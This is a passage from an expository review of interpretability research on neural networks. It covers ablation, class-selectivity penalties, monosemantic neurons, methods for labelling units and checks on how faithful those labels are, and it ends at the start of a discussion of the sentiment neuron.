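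Hayne and colleagues also trained simple classifiers to recognise a class from each group's activations. The classifiers did well even with groups of units that responded more to other classes than to the target, but removing such groups did not affect the network's ability to recognise the target. A set of units can therefore contain easily extracted information that the network does not depend on.

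### What each measure can settle

The measures give different results partly because they measure different things. Suppose a network gets a picture right exactly when unit C and at least one of units A and B are working. A and B are copies of each other, and unit D does nothing. Removing one unit at a time makes C look essential and A and B look as useless as D.

*Understanding Task Representations in Neural Networks via Bayesian Ablation* (2025) describes a way to tell them apart. Instead of removing one unit, the method considers many combinations of working and ablated units and looks at those that leave the network correct. If all combinations are equally likely to begin with, Bayes' rule gives

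P(combination | correct) ∝ P(correct | combination)

A unit's importance is 1 minus the entropy, in bits, of whether it is working in these successful combinations. It is 0 if the unit is working in exactly half of them, and 1 if it is working in all of them. (It would also be 1 for a unit that always had to be off.) In the made-up network, 6 of the 16 combinations succeed:

| Unit | Harm when removed alone | Working in successful combinations | Importance |
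|---|---|---|---|
| A | None | 4 of 6 | 0.08 |
| B | None | 4 of 6 | 0.08 |
| C | Total | 6 of 6 | 1 |
| D | None | 3 of 6 | 0 |

The copies now score above the useless unit, though far below the essential one.

Removing a single unit and measuring overall accuracy can show that the network still performs well on average without it, but not that the unit's information is unimportant. A drop in accuracy on a particular class can show what the unit is used for, if researchers control for chance. Removing a set of units tests whether the network can perform without all of them at once, and keeping only that set tests whether they are sufficient. These tests provide evidence about interpretable units in particular only if researchers also measure how closely the units match concepts, not just classes.

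Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, propose a stricter test. Researchers would ablate units selective for some feature, such as curves, and measure accuracy on pictures of round objects. If single units carry the feature, accuracy should fall more when the ablated units are more selective. The researchers would then ablate a direction that represents curves across many units. If accuracy falls further than it did with single units, the network relies more on the distributed code. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) also recommends ablating directions, after finding that single units in a small language model had almost no effect by themselves. It attributes this to redundancy rather than irrelevance.

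That comparison has a weakness too. In the made-up network, the direction that adds A and B together is a combination of units, so ablating it silences both copies and the network fails completely, while ablating A or B alone does nothing. Under the proposed test, this would count as a distributed code even if A and B were both perfectly readable bed units. A fair comparison would be between ablating the direction and ablating all the copies together.

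Ablation also cannot show whether a network had to learn selective units to do the task well, whichever measure is used. Training adjusted all the other weights while the unit was present, so the damage from removing it shows only what that network came to depend on. To test whether selective units were necessary, Leavitt and Morcos trained new networks with a penalty on class selectivity.

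## Whether networks need selective units at all

Leavitt and Morcos built their penalty into the quantity that training tries to reduce. An image classifier normally learns by lowering its *cross-entropy*, an error score that is high when the network gives the correct class a low probability. They added a second term:

loss = cross-entropy − α × μ_SI

Here μ_SI is the average class selectivity of the network's units, on the same 0-to-1 scale as before, and α is a number the researchers choose. When α is negative, selective units raise the loss, so training reduces selectivity; a positive α has the opposite effect.

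Suppose one set of weights gives a cross-entropy of 1.20 and an average selectivity of 0.35, while another gives 1.25 and 0.22. Ordinary training would favour the first. With α = −1 the losses become 1.55 and 1.47, so training would favour the second, even though its predictions are slightly worse, because its units are less selective. With α = 1 the losses become 0.85 and 1.03, so training would favour the first by a wider margin than ordinary training does.

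The researchers excluded the output layer from the average because its units represent the classes and so have to be selective. They trained 20 copies of each network at each value of α.

### Accuracy with less selectivity and with more

They tested two networks on CIFAR-10 and a third, ResNet18, on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes with 500 small training pictures each:

| Network | Selectivity without the penalty | Selectivity with the penalty | Change in accuracy |
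|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | 0.35 | 0.22 | +2.0 points |
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | 0.35 | 0.12 | Not significant |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | 0.22 | About 0.09 | None |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | 0.22 | About 0.01 | About −2 points |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 0.35 | 0.07 | −0.5 points |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 0.35 | 0.03 | About −1 point |

The improvement in ResNet18, from 51.6% to 53.6%, suggests that the selectivity it normally learns may hold it back a little. The gain may also have little to do with selectivity, since only one of the three networks improved and many constraints on training raise accuracy on small datasets by making the pictures harder to memorise. The two CIFAR-10 networks provide better evidence about whether networks need selective units, because they lost little accuracy when their units had almost no selectivity left.

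Raising selectivity did much more harm. ResNet18 became significantly less accurate at the smallest positive α that Leavitt and Morcos tried, and its accuracy fell to about 25% at α = 5. They ruled out two uninteresting explanations. One was that networks lost capacity because some units had stopped responding to anything. This did happen in ResNet20, but when they switched to a nonlinear function that prevents it, the dead units disappeared and accuracy still collapsed. The other was that units scored as highly selective only because they responded to almost no pictures. But when ResNet20 had already lost 5 points of accuracy, most of its units still responded to over 80% of the pictures.

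The effects also depended on the layer. Penalising selectivity in only the first three layers improved ResNet18 and hardly affected ResNet20. In the last three layers, the same penalty improved ResNet18 by less than half a point at best and made ResNet20 worse. Leavitt and Morcos concluded that networks need selectivity less in early layers than in late ones.

### Whether the selectivity had only moved

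A network could satisfy the penalty just by rotating a layer, which would make each unit less selective but lose no information.

To test for this, the researchers used canonical correlation analysis, which finds the combinations of units in two networks that correlate most strongly. It gives a distance of 0 if one layer is a rotated copy of the other. Networks trained with a penalty were further from ordinary networks than from one another, for every value of α except the weakest in ResNet18. So the penalty had changed more than the axes, although this doesn't show that the additional change was in selectivity.

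In a second, more direct check, Leavitt and Morcos searched each layer for the rotation that would make the new axes as selective as possible, then measured the selectivity along those axes on different pictures. This gives a rough upper bound on how much selectivity a network could have along directions other than its single units. The bound fell as the penalty grew stronger, so the selectivity hadn't all moved to other directions.

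This check also helps with a weakness in the selectivity score. A unit that averages 6 for its preferred class and 2 for the others has a selectivity of 0.5. Adding 10 to all its activations lowers the score to (16 − 12) / (16 + 12) = 0.14, even though the unit distinguishes the classes as well as before and the next layer can subtract the 10. A network could lower the penalty this way without losing information. But the researchers subtracted the lowest value along each rotated axis before scoring it, which removes any such constant. The bound still fell.

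The last two convolutional layers were an exception. The bound there stayed about the same however strong the penalty was, so any selectivity that individual units lost was still available in combinations of units. This makes sense because the output layer has to separate the classes using weighted sums of its inputs, so the network needs class information near the output even if the penalty changes how that information is spread over the units.

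### Accuracy and readable units can change separately

The penalty acts on class selectivity, while Network Dissection measures how well units match concepts. Experiments with other training methods suggest that the number of concept-matching units can also change substantially with little effect on accuracy.

In their longer account of Network Dissection, Zhou and colleagues compared versions of AlexNet trained on the same photographs of places. Three copies with different random starting weights all reached about 50.0% accuracy and had similar numbers of concept detectors. A version with batch normalisation reached 50.5% but had far fewer detectors. They suggest, but did not directly test, that batch normalisation evens out the scale of the activations, which makes it easier for training to rotate a layer's axes. This would have an effect similar to the random rotations they had applied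 themselves.

The number of detectors can also rise while accuracy stays level. When Zhou and colleagues removed AlexNet's fully connected layers and widened its last convolutional layer from 256 to 768 units, accuracy changed by only about half a point, but many more concepts had a matching unit. Widening the layer further, to 1,024 or 2,048 units, added few new concepts. *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022) reports a similar result in very small networks. When networks started training with negative biases, which make units harder to activate, more of their units ended up responding to a single feature. This usually happened without significantly reducing performance, though networks of some sizes did slightly worse.

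The results for dropout are less clear. In their ablation study, Zhou and colleagues switched off a random half of the channels in AlexNet's last convolutional layer at each training step. This spread class information across the layer, so removing any one channel did much less harm to the class it affected most. Far fewer units matched concepts. Here accuracy did fall, by 2%, and single units in the layer below became more important to particular classes, apparently compensating for the change. Some of the specialisation seems to have moved to a layer where dropout could not disrupt it.

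Zhou and colleagues concluded from the batch normalisation result that interpretability is neither necessary for accuracy nor an obstacle to it. However, they also found that, across networks trained on different tasks, those with more object detectors tended to produce activations more useful for classifying new sets of pictures. Training on a task that requires a network to distinguish many objects might increase both the number of detectors and the usefulness of the activations, without either causing the other.

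### The first pass through the training data

If networks can do without selective units, it is odd that they learn them. In *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023) looked for the reason in how selectivity changes during training. They trained ResNet-50, a larger relative of ResNet18, on ImageNet for 90 *epochs*, or passes through the training pictures. Selectivity rose sharply in every part of the network during the first epoch. Within a few epochs, it fell and levelled off in the early and middle layers, but it stayed high in the last group of layers.

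They then applied Leavitt and Morcos's penalty to the early and middle layers, at a strength of α = −20. The network learned much less well when the penalty began at the start of training, but did almost as well as a network with no penalty when the penalty began after one to five epochs. The penalty was therefore harmful during the first epoch, but not too strong for the network in general.

This limits the earlier conclusion that selectivity is unnecessary, but other runs in the same study show that it does so only narrowly. A weak penalty (α = −1) made little difference, even when applied from the start. When the researchers lifted the strong penalty after four epochs, the network caught up by about epoch 20, but it never caught up if the penalty stayed on. Early selectivity seems to help a network start learning, but a network can recover from missing it. Encouraging extra selectivity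 in the first epochs made the network worse.

Ranadive and colleagues suggest that a network early in training behaves almost like a single weighted sum, so its early layers can learn crude signals for each class and pass them almost directly to the output. The activations of early and late layers were indeed very similar in the first epochs and much less similar afterwards. On this view, the selective units in the early and middle layers of a trained network remain from this initial stage. The researchers say they don't know how these units help training succeed.

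Their ablations also help explain why earlier studies disagreed about selective units. In the early and middle layers of the fully trained network, removing the most selective channels did less damage than removing random ones, as Morcos and colleagues would have predicted. In the last group of layers, removing the most selective channels did more damage than removing random ones. AlexNet's bed unit and the 20 units that VGG-16 needed to recognise ski resorts were in the last convolutional layer of their networks, where we would now expect selective units to matter.

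### Doing without a unit and not using it

Leavitt and Morcos concluded that class selectivity in single units is neither necessary nor sufficient for a network to perform well. Their experiments support this for image classifiers, at least after the start of training, but they don't rule out that ordinary networks use their selective units.

The networks with low selectivity have different weights and learned another way to do the task. Their success shows that this way works, but it isn't evidence about what happens inside a network trained without the penalty. Removing AlexNet's bed unit badly hurt its accuracy on youth hostels, and would have done so even if somebody had trained another AlexNet with the same overall accuracy and no bed unit. To find out what a particular network uses, researchers have to intervene in that network.

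The results also can't settle whether networks need units that match concepts, because a perfect concept detector, like the hypothetical bed unit, can have low class selectivity. This can happen even with 200 classes if the concept is common enough. A grass unit with an average activation of 6 for 100 of the 200 classes and 0 for the rest would have a selectivity of 0.34, close to the average for ResNet18 without any penalty. A unit for something equally common in every class, such as the colour red, would score 0.

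A penalty on class selectivity could therefore leave such units unaffected, or even favour them over units tied to one class. Leavitt and Morcos measured selectivity in their networks but not how well the units matched concepts, so their low-selectivity networks might have had fewer readable units than usual, or more. The batch normalisation result is more relevant because the researchers did count concepts, but the network still had some detectors and may have relied on them.

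Leavitt and Morcos noted that they had tested only convolutional networks trained to classify images, and that other tasks might give different results. Later work on language models has not produced a clear answer.

### Single-feature neurons in larger models

Wang, Di and colleagues (2023), in *Learning from Emergence*, proposed that large models perform better partly because they have fewer *monosemantic* neurons, meaning neurons that respond to only one feature. They began with neurons that respond to French text in the Pythia family of language models. Switching off such a neuron made a model worse at French, but less so in larger models. Larger models may depend less on monosemantic neurons in general, or they may have more copies of each one.

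Wang and colleagues then designed a method to discourage these neurons during training. They showed mathematically that simply blocking the neurons' activity makes a network more monosemantic, so they trained the network to activate them less and to work without them. They report that the method worked well on language, image and physics-simulation tasks.

Their way of finding the neurons makes this harder to interpret. To avoid needing labelled features, they scored each activation *z* by how unusual it was for that neuron:

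φ = (*z* − mean)² / variance

A neuron that outputs 1 for one input in a hundred and 0 for the rest scores about 99 whenever it is active. The score is the same whether those inputs are all in French or are half French and half recipes. The method discourages neurons that respond rarely and strongly, which need not have a single meaning.

Yan, Xiang and colleagues (2024) disputed the hypothesis in *Encourage or Inhibit Monosemanticity?* They scored neurons using their weights and biases, and found no consistent relationship between the scores and model size. Among the Pythia models, for example, the 410-million-parameter model scored higher than the 6.9-billion-parameter model, but the 1-billion-parameter model scored lower than the 1.4-billion-parameter model. They recommended encouraging monosemanticity instead, and reported that models learned people's preferences between answers better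 when training also made the models' activations for different inputs less alike.

We can learn little about single neurons from that second result, because Yan and colleagues measured similarity by the cosine between two lists of activations, which stays the same if we rotate the layer. A layer with a neuron for each concept would get the same score as a rotated version that spreads each concept across many neurons. Neither study therefore shows whether a language model works better with or without single-meaning neurons.

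A more recent study suggests why both could find some support. In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) looked for pairs of neurons in separately trained models, one in each model, that were each other's closest match on the same inputs. They studied language models with up to 30 billion parameters and vision models with up to 5 billion. The number of matching neurons grew roughly as the total number of neurons raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.7. A model with ten times as many neurons would thus have about three to five times as many matching ones, but their share of all neurons would fall to between a third and a half of what it was in the smaller model.

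The matching neurons also became more selective as models grew, while the rest did not. The comparison itself produces some of this difference, because a neuron that mixes several features in a way specific to one model is unlikely to have a match in another. That alone wouldn't explain why the difference grows with model size.

Dravid and colleagues explain the pattern as the result of features competing for a limited number of neurons. Let *w* be the importance of a feature and *s* how cleanly a single neuron isolates it. The network gains *w* × log(1 + *s*) from each feature, so making an already clean feature cleaner helps less and less, and the total of all the *s* values cannot exceed a budget that grows with the number of neurons. Suppose the features have importance 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on:

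| Budget | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Feature 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 7 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 18.8 | 15 | 3 | 0.8 | 0 |

With more than twice the budget, the best allocation isolates the first two features much more cleanly and a third only partly. The less important features stay mixed across neurons. A dedicated unit would then be worth its share of the budget only for a few very useful features, which would explain why networks form selective units that they could do without. The researchers assume that training finds the best allocation, but they have not derived this from how training works.

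They also used a single neuron in a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model to pick out JavaScript from a collection of code in several languages. It did so almost perfectly, scoring 0.98 out of 1. This makes the neuron useful for sorting code, but they did not switch it off to find out whether Pythia's ability to write JavaScript depends on it.

### Claims that an experiment could refute

In their paper on falsifiable research, Leavitt and Morcos argue more broadly that researchers too often accept an explanation of a network because it is intuitive and comes with attractive pictures. Their main cautionary example is saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that supposedly led to a network's decision. Other researchers had found that when they replaced a network's weights with random ones, many methods for making these maps produced nearly the same map as before. The maps looked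 convincing because they picked out edges, which people also find important, not because they described the network.

They see a similar risk in explaining networks through single units, and show how to turn a vague claim into one that could be proved wrong. No result could contradict the claim that selective neurons are "the foundation" of how a network functions. The prediction that a network will contain selective neurons could be wrong, but confirming it would show little, since the network might not depend on them. A better hypothesis is that removing them will lower accuracy. An even better one specifies which pictures the removal should affect, as in their proposed test with curves.

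Their own penalty meets this standard, because each possible result would have meant something different. A fall in accuracy would have suggested that networks need selectivity, a rise that it harms them, and no change that it is irrelevant. But they go beyond what the penalty tested when they suggest that class selectivity may be a "red herring" for understanding networks and that researchers should concentrate on distributed representations. To extend their conclusion to concepts, researchers would have to penalise the overlap between each unit's activity and labelled objects such as beds and trees, check that no rotation of the layer restores the matches, and see whether accuracy falls.

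## Whether a unit's label describes what it responds to

An experiment that penalised matches with beds and trees would depend on accurate labels, as do earlier results about "bed units" and "snow units". Researchers who checked such labels on a wider range of inputs have often found that they describe only a small part of what activates the unit, though both sides of the debate usually assume that a unit called "bed" responds to beds.

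### How researchers label units

The simplest method is to look at the inputs that activate a unit most, as Zhou and colleagues' raters did with 60 images per unit. Another is to have a program change a picture step by step to raise the unit's activation, then ask people to name what they see in the result. Network Dissection uses IoU to score how well a unit matches a concept, but its masks cover only the top 0.5% of the unit's activations. For text, Steven Bills and others at OpenAI automated the labelling in 2023. They gave GPT-4 excerpts that strongly activated a neuron in GPT-2 XL, an older and smaller language model, and GPT-4 wrote a short explanation such as "days of the week".

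All four methods concentrate on a unit's strongest responses, where a pattern is easiest to see. Synthesised images can mislead even about these responses. Leavitt and Morcos repeat an example from Ferenc Huszár about a neuron that responds to random noise, like the static on an old television. A program searching for the image that produces the strongest response might generate a plain grey square, which looks nothing like that noise.

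### A bed unit at two thresholds

Two numbers describe how well a unit detects a concept at a given threshold. *Precision* is the share of inputs above the threshold that show the concept, and *recall* is the share of inputs showing the concept that are above the threshold. Suppose that 2,000 photographs in a collection of 100,000 show beds, and that the 100 photographs that most activate a unit are all among them. The unit is also moderately active for thousands of others:

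| Threshold | Beds above it | Other photographs above it | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 100 | 0 | 100% | 5% |
| 2 | 1,600 | 6,400 | 20% | 80% |

At the higher threshold the unit misses 95% of the beds, and at the lower one four out of five photographs that activate it show something else. It is therefore not the perfect bed detector that its top 100 photographs suggest. We can't tell from the top 100 whether those 6,400 photographs mostly show sofas, curtains and piles of laundry, in which case "rumpled fabric" would be a better label, or a mixture that nobody has a word for.

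Moderate activations matter because the rest of the network seems to use them. Oikarinen and Weng (2024) found in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* that the highest range of activations accounts for only a very small percentage of a neuron's causal effect. The inputs that caused lower activations were often very different from the top inputs and could not be reliably predicted from them.

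### Object detectors in image classifiers

In *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs…*, Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) applied several measures to the same units. They ran ImageNet's 1.3 million photographs through AlexNet, kept the 721,536 that it classified correctly, and analysed about 5,200 units in three late layers. For each unit they calculated the precision among the 60 images that activated it most and the class selectivity score that Morcos and colleagues had used. They also measured recall at perfect precision, which is the share of a class's images that activated the unit more than any image from another class did.

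The measures gave very different results. In the last hidden layer, 1,487 of the 2,239 units analysed had a class selectivity above 0.9, but only 14 had a precision above 0.9. The highest recall any unit reached at perfect precision was 8%.

One unit looked like a detector of Monarch butterflies, since Monarchs appeared in 59 of the 60 images that activated it most. But those 59 were only about 5% of the 1,241 Monarchs in the collection, and another 72 did not activate the unit at all. When Gale and colleagues lowered the activation threshold to the level that best separated Monarchs from everything else, about 99% of the photographs above it were not of Monarchs.

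The results differed again for synthesised images. The researchers made 100 images for each unit and asked volunteers whether the set had an object, animal or place in common. People said yes 71% of the time for the output units, which represent the classes, but 22% of the time for units in the last convolutional layer. Only 4.3% of the units in that layer had image sets in which at least 80% of people saw a common object. Volunteers named one of these units "dogs", and the photograph that most activated it was of a retriever, but by class selectivity it was a unit for computer monitors.

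Gale and colleagues, who included Bowers, the defender of grandmother cells, concluded that these networks do not learn object detectors in their hidden layers. They accept that this depends on the definition, and suggest that a detector should respond to most members of its category and that most of the images it responds to should belong to that category. Bowers and others had earlier found units with perfect precision and recall for single letters or words in small recurrent networks, which process a sequence step by step. The results might differ because those networks had to keep several words in memory at once, a task in which distributed codes risk producing "ghost" items, whereas AlexNet handles one picture at a time. They might instead differ because the recurrent networks were far smaller.

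The conclusion is too broad in one respect, because the study used ImageNet's classes as its concepts. A unit that detected wheels perfectly would have failed as a detector of any class. The researchers also checked the three units in other networks with the highest IoU for buses, and none reached 75% precision among its top images. But they again judged each photograph by its class, so a bus in the background of a photograph from another class counted as an error.

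### One neuron with three meanings

A unit's strongest responses can support a confident label in one collection of texts and an unrelated label in another. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied a language model that Google released in 2018. BERT represents a sentence with 768 numbers, and the researchers treated each number as a neuron. The questions from the website Quora that most activated neuron 221 asked what particular songs meant. The Wikipedia passages that most activated it began with dates and described historical events, and the sentences from novels that most activated it described people taking things out of pockets and briefcases.

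The same thing happened with other neurons. Annotators looked at sets of ten sentences without knowing whether the sentences were top-activating or random. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the top-activating sets for neurons, 82% of the top-activating sets for random directions, and only 14% of the sets of random sentences. On average, each neuron had 2.5 different patterns across four datasets.

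Bolukbasi and colleagues offer three explanations. Each collection occupies its own region of BERT's activation space, so the sentences furthest along a direction come from a different region in each collection. BERT also places similar sentences close together, so the ten furthest along any direction tend to resemble one another. Finally, some annotators see patterns more readily than others. One averaged 1.6 patterns per set, while two averaged fewer than 0.6.

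Some of the structure was real. The researchers sorted sentences into five bands by how strongly they activated a neuron, then counted the words in each band. Within a single collection, the word's count rose or fell steadily across the bands for 23% to 30% of word–neuron pairs, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. Only 1.9% of pairs showed a steady trend in all four collections, but chance alone would produce almost no such pairs.

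BERT's 768 numbers are the final state of its residual stream, where there is no obvious reason for single axes to be special, so it is unsurprising that random directions did as well as neurons. The result might not hold for the neurons inside BERT's layers. The warning about relying on one dataset applies more widely, because any method that looks at top examples depends on which examples the dataset contains.

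### Labels that combine concepts

A polysemantic unit is hard to label even on one dataset, because any single concept leaves out part of what activates it. In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, Mu and Andreas (2020) extended Network Dissection by allowing labels such as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". Their program starts with the single concepts that best match a unit, joins each to another concept with AND, OR or NOT, keeps the ten formulas with the highest IoU, and repeats. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) points out that this shortcut can miss the best formula, and describes a search that always finds it. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025) replaces the human annotations with ones made by a model, so users can add concepts nobody has labelled by hand.

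Mu and Andreas tested the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet18 trained on images of places. Labeling units with formulas of up to ten concepts, instead of single concepts, raised the average IoU from 0.059 to 0.099. For one unit, Network Dissection's best label was "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. The longer formula included pitches, volleyball courts, baseball fields and tennis courts, excluded football fields, and scored 0.17. The unit seems to respond to sports fields in general, and "bullring" was the closest single label.

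Some improvement was inevitable, since single-concept labels are a special case of the longer formulas. The researchers therefore also inspected 128 units by hand. They judged that 69% responded to a meaningful combination and that 31% were polysemantic. A unit with a strange formula was not always polysemantic. For example, the objects in "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" all have vertical rails, which the dataset had no label for.

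The formulas also predicted some of the network's mistakes. The unit for water that isn't blue contributed strongly to the class "swimming hole", and when Mu and Andreas made the water in a picture blue, the network changed its answer to "grotto". In another network, which judged whether one sentence follows from another, a neuron responded to the word "nobody" in the second sentence and pushed the answer towards "contradiction". Given a sentence about three women preparing a meal, the network wrongly labelled "Nobody but the ladies are cooking" a contradiction. The neurons with the best-fitting labels in this network tended to be active when it was less accurate. This is because a simple formula fits a crude shortcut well, so an accurate label can show that a network has learned something shallow.

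These formulas still describe only the top 0.5% of activations in the image network. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, look for a separate formula for each of several activation ranges. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) gives each concept its own range, based on the average and standard deviation of the neuron's activation for that concept. Oikarinen and Weng use a weighted sum of concepts, in which "bed" might have a large weight and "sofa" a smaller one. In *Beyond Top Activations* (2025), people judged explanations on inputs beyond those that activate a neuron most, and the weighted sums did best of the five methods tested. New methods, including a better way of choosing which inputs to show people, together cut the study's estimated cost from $108,000 to $720, so cost is no longer much of a reason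 to judge labels by top examples alone.

### Testing GPT-4's explanations

Bills and others had GPT-4 predict each neuron's activations from the explanation GPT-4 had written, and scored the explanation by the correlation between predicted and real activations. About 1,700 neurons, the top 0.6%, scored at least 0.8. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested 300 of these in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*. For each explanation, another language model wrote 20 words or phrases that fitted it and put them into sentences. The researchers also searched a large body of text for strings that activated the neuron, and the model judged whether those strings fitted the explanation.

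The neurons were active for only 64% of the strings that fitted their labels, and only 50% of the strings that activated them fitted. Huang and colleagues call the first figure precision and the second recall, because they treat the label as a prediction about the neuron. The neuron labelled "days of the week", for instance, was active for Wednesday but not for Thursday, and it was active in a sentence about Philadelphia that mentioned no day.

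Such explanations can get high scores because the score depends on only ten excerpts, five that strongly activate the neuron and five random ones. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000", but its explanation is "the years 2000 and 2001". If one excerpt in a thousand contains "2001", the chance that at least one of the five random excerpts contains it is about 0.5%, so the mistake will almost always go unnoticed.

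Vague wording also makes some explanations harder to prove wrong. More than 30% of the explanations contain the phrase "related to", and it is unclear whether "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" includes question marks.

Huang and colleagues then tested whether the neurons affect what the model does. For a prompt such as "The year after 2023 is", they replaced a neuron's activation with the one it had for "The year after 2000 is". If the neuron carries the year, the model should now answer 2001. They applied this test to tasks such as converting miles to kilometres, changing a verb's tense and naming capitals, using the neurons whose explanations best fitted each task. On most tasks, these neurons had about as much effect as random ones, though neurons for numbers did somewhat better. No single neuron changed the model's behaviour as expected in any task.

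Supporters of distributed codes would predict the failure of single neurons. But Huang and colleagues also chose neurons by measuring which were active for the relevant words and inactive for the others, and these had much more effect than random neurons. So neurons that really matched the concept did matter as a group, and much of the problem was that GPT-4's explanations failed to identify them.

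### Scores that miss bad labels

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, compared 18 ways of scoring a label. They reasoned that if a label is right, making it worse should lower its score. In one check, they randomly removed half of a concept's labels, which makes the concept too narrow. In the other, they randomly labelled extra inputs until the concept was twice as common, which makes it too broad. For the made-up bed unit at the lower threshold, the checks would give:

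| Photographs labelled "bed" | Precision | Recall | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 2,000 real beds | 20% | 80% | 0.19 |
| A random half of them | 10% | 80% | 0.10 |
| The real beds and 2,000 random others | 22% | 43% | 0.17 |

Recall doesn't change when half the labels are missing, and precision rises slightly when half of them are wrong. Only IoU falls in both cases. Real labels can also be wrong and still score perfectly on recall or precision. A unit that responds to all cats and dogs and nothing else has perfect recall for "dog" and perfect precision for "animal", although "dog" is too narrow and "animal" is too broad.

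Only five of the 18 scores passed both checks: IoU, ordinary correlation, cosine similarity, and two that combine precision with recall. Judging a label by the top-activating inputs, which measures precision alone, never detected the extra labels. The mixture of top and random excerpts that Bills and others used detected them for only 60% of neurons. Correlation passed when the researchers calculated it over inputs chosen evenly. *NeuronScope* (2026), a newer method for explaining polysemantic neurons in language models, uses correlation on data held back for testing.

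Oikarinen and colleagues also tested the scores on units whose meaning they already knew, such as those in a classifier's output layer. Correlation was best at ranking correct labels above wrong ones, at 0.88 out of 1, followed by cosine similarity. IoU reached 0.81 and top-activating inputs 0.67. The researchers describe their checks as necessary but not sufficient. A score that passes can still be misleading about a unit if the dataset is too narrow, as it was for BERT.

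### Guarantees and what they assume

A good score can also be a fluke of the inputs that researchers happened to use. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, calculated how large such flukes can be. Suppose we score |*C*| candidate concepts on *n* randomly drawn pictures, using accuracy, the share of pictures on which unit and concept agree. With probability at least 1 − δ, every measured score is within

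√( ln(2|*C*| / δ) / 2*n* )

of its true value. The label with the highest measured score is then at most twice this distance worse than the best candidate. For 1,000 concepts, 10,000 pictures and δ = 0.05, the distance is 0.023.

For IoU, *n* counts only the pictures in which the unit is active or the concept is present. With 500 such pictures, the distance grows to 0.10, well above the average IoU of 0.059 that Mu and Andreas found for single concepts. Accuracy has a tighter guarantee but is a poor score, and it failed both checks by Oikarinen and colleagues. At the higher threshold, the bed unit is active for 100 photographs, and its activity matches the label "bed" on 98.1% of the collection. It would match any unrelated concept that appears in only ten other photographs on 99.89%.

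Yan and colleagues tested how much a label depends on the sample by drawing 100 new datasets from the original one, allowing repeats, and labelling the unit on each. They then collected the most frequent labels until the set covered at least 95 of the 100 runs, which gave the unit several candidate labels instead of one. They applied this to Network Dissection and to CLIP-Dissect, which finds labels using a model trained on pictures and captions. Network Dissection's labels were more stable and more concrete. CLIP-Dissect produced some odd labels, such as "bibliographic", but also found "birding" for a unit where Network Dissection missed it.

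They also prove a minimum probability that the set contains the right label, if that label is among the candidates and beats all the others by a clear margin. For many units, it is doubtful that these conditions hold. The unit for vertical rails had no correct label among its candidates, and a polysemantic unit may have several that fit about equally well. The proof also treats the 100 runs as independent, although they all reuse the same pictures. Neither guarantee extends to a different kind of data, so a neuron like BERT's 221 could have one stable label on Quora questions and another on novels.

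### Imperfect labels and their baselines

A label can be wrong about most of what activates a unit and still be informative. When the bed unit's activation is above 2, the chance that the photograph shows a bed is 20%, compared with 2% for a photograph chosen at random. The Monarch unit is also informative. Only about 0.17% of the photographs showed Monarchs, so even a good test would have produced mostly false alarms. At the best threshold, the percentage of Monarch photographs that activated the unit was 82 points higher than the percentage of other photographs that did. The unit would be a poor detector by itself, but later layers could combine it with other units to recognise Monarchs well, as we would expect in a sparse code.

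GPT-4's explanations also look better when compared with random ones. Huang and colleagues combined precision and recall into a single score, and the explanations averaged 0.56 out of 1, compared with 0.00 when the researchers paired explanations with neurons at random.

The strength of this reply depends on the baseline. The top sentences for BERT's neurons had much more in common than random sentences did, but no more than the top sentences for random directions, which gives no reason to single out the neurons. GPT-4's explanations predicted activations far better than random explanations did, but on most tasks the neurons chosen using them had no more effect than random neurons. An imperfect label can therefore be a useful clue to what is in the input without being evidence that the unit is special or that the network relies on it.

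## Whether neurons or learned features carry concepts in language models

The best-known neuron in a language model tracks whether a review is positive or negative, and its label, "sentiment", describes it unusually well. Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) reported it in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*. Other researchers confirmed that it tracks sentiment but questioned how much it matters. Since then, much of the work on language models has shifted from neurons to learned features, which are directions that a second network finds in a layer's activity.

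### The sentiment neuron

Radford and colleagues trained a recurrent network with 4,096 units on 82 million Amazon reviews, solely to predict the next character. They then ran labelled reviews through the network, recorded the units' values at the end of each review, and trained a classifier to predict sentiment from a weighted sum of those values. A penalty on the size of the weights pushed unhelpful ones to zero. According to OpenAI's *Unsupervised sentiment neuron*, the classifier used surprisingly few units, which led the researchers to a single unit that tracked sentiment.

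A single cut-off on this unit correctly classified the sentiment of 92.30% of IMDB film reviews. A classifier that used all 4,096 units did only slightly better, at 92.88%. Radford and colleagues took this to suggest that one number represented almost everything the network had retained about sentiment.

They also made the network write reviews with the unit fixed at 1 or −1. With the unit at 1, it wrote sentences such as "Best hammock ever!", and at −1 it wrote "A waste of time and money", although some negative reviews still contained positive sentences. So the unit matched a concept and could change the output in the expected way. However, fixing a unit at an extreme value doesn't show how much the network normally depends on it.

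Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, trained their own copy of the network and found a sentiment neuron there too, with the signs reversed. Using the original network, they then trained sentiment classifiers with and without the neuron:

| Accuracy | Stanford film sentences | Rotten Tomatoes | Customer reviews | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All neurons | 91.76% | 87.52% | 91.38% | 92.28% |
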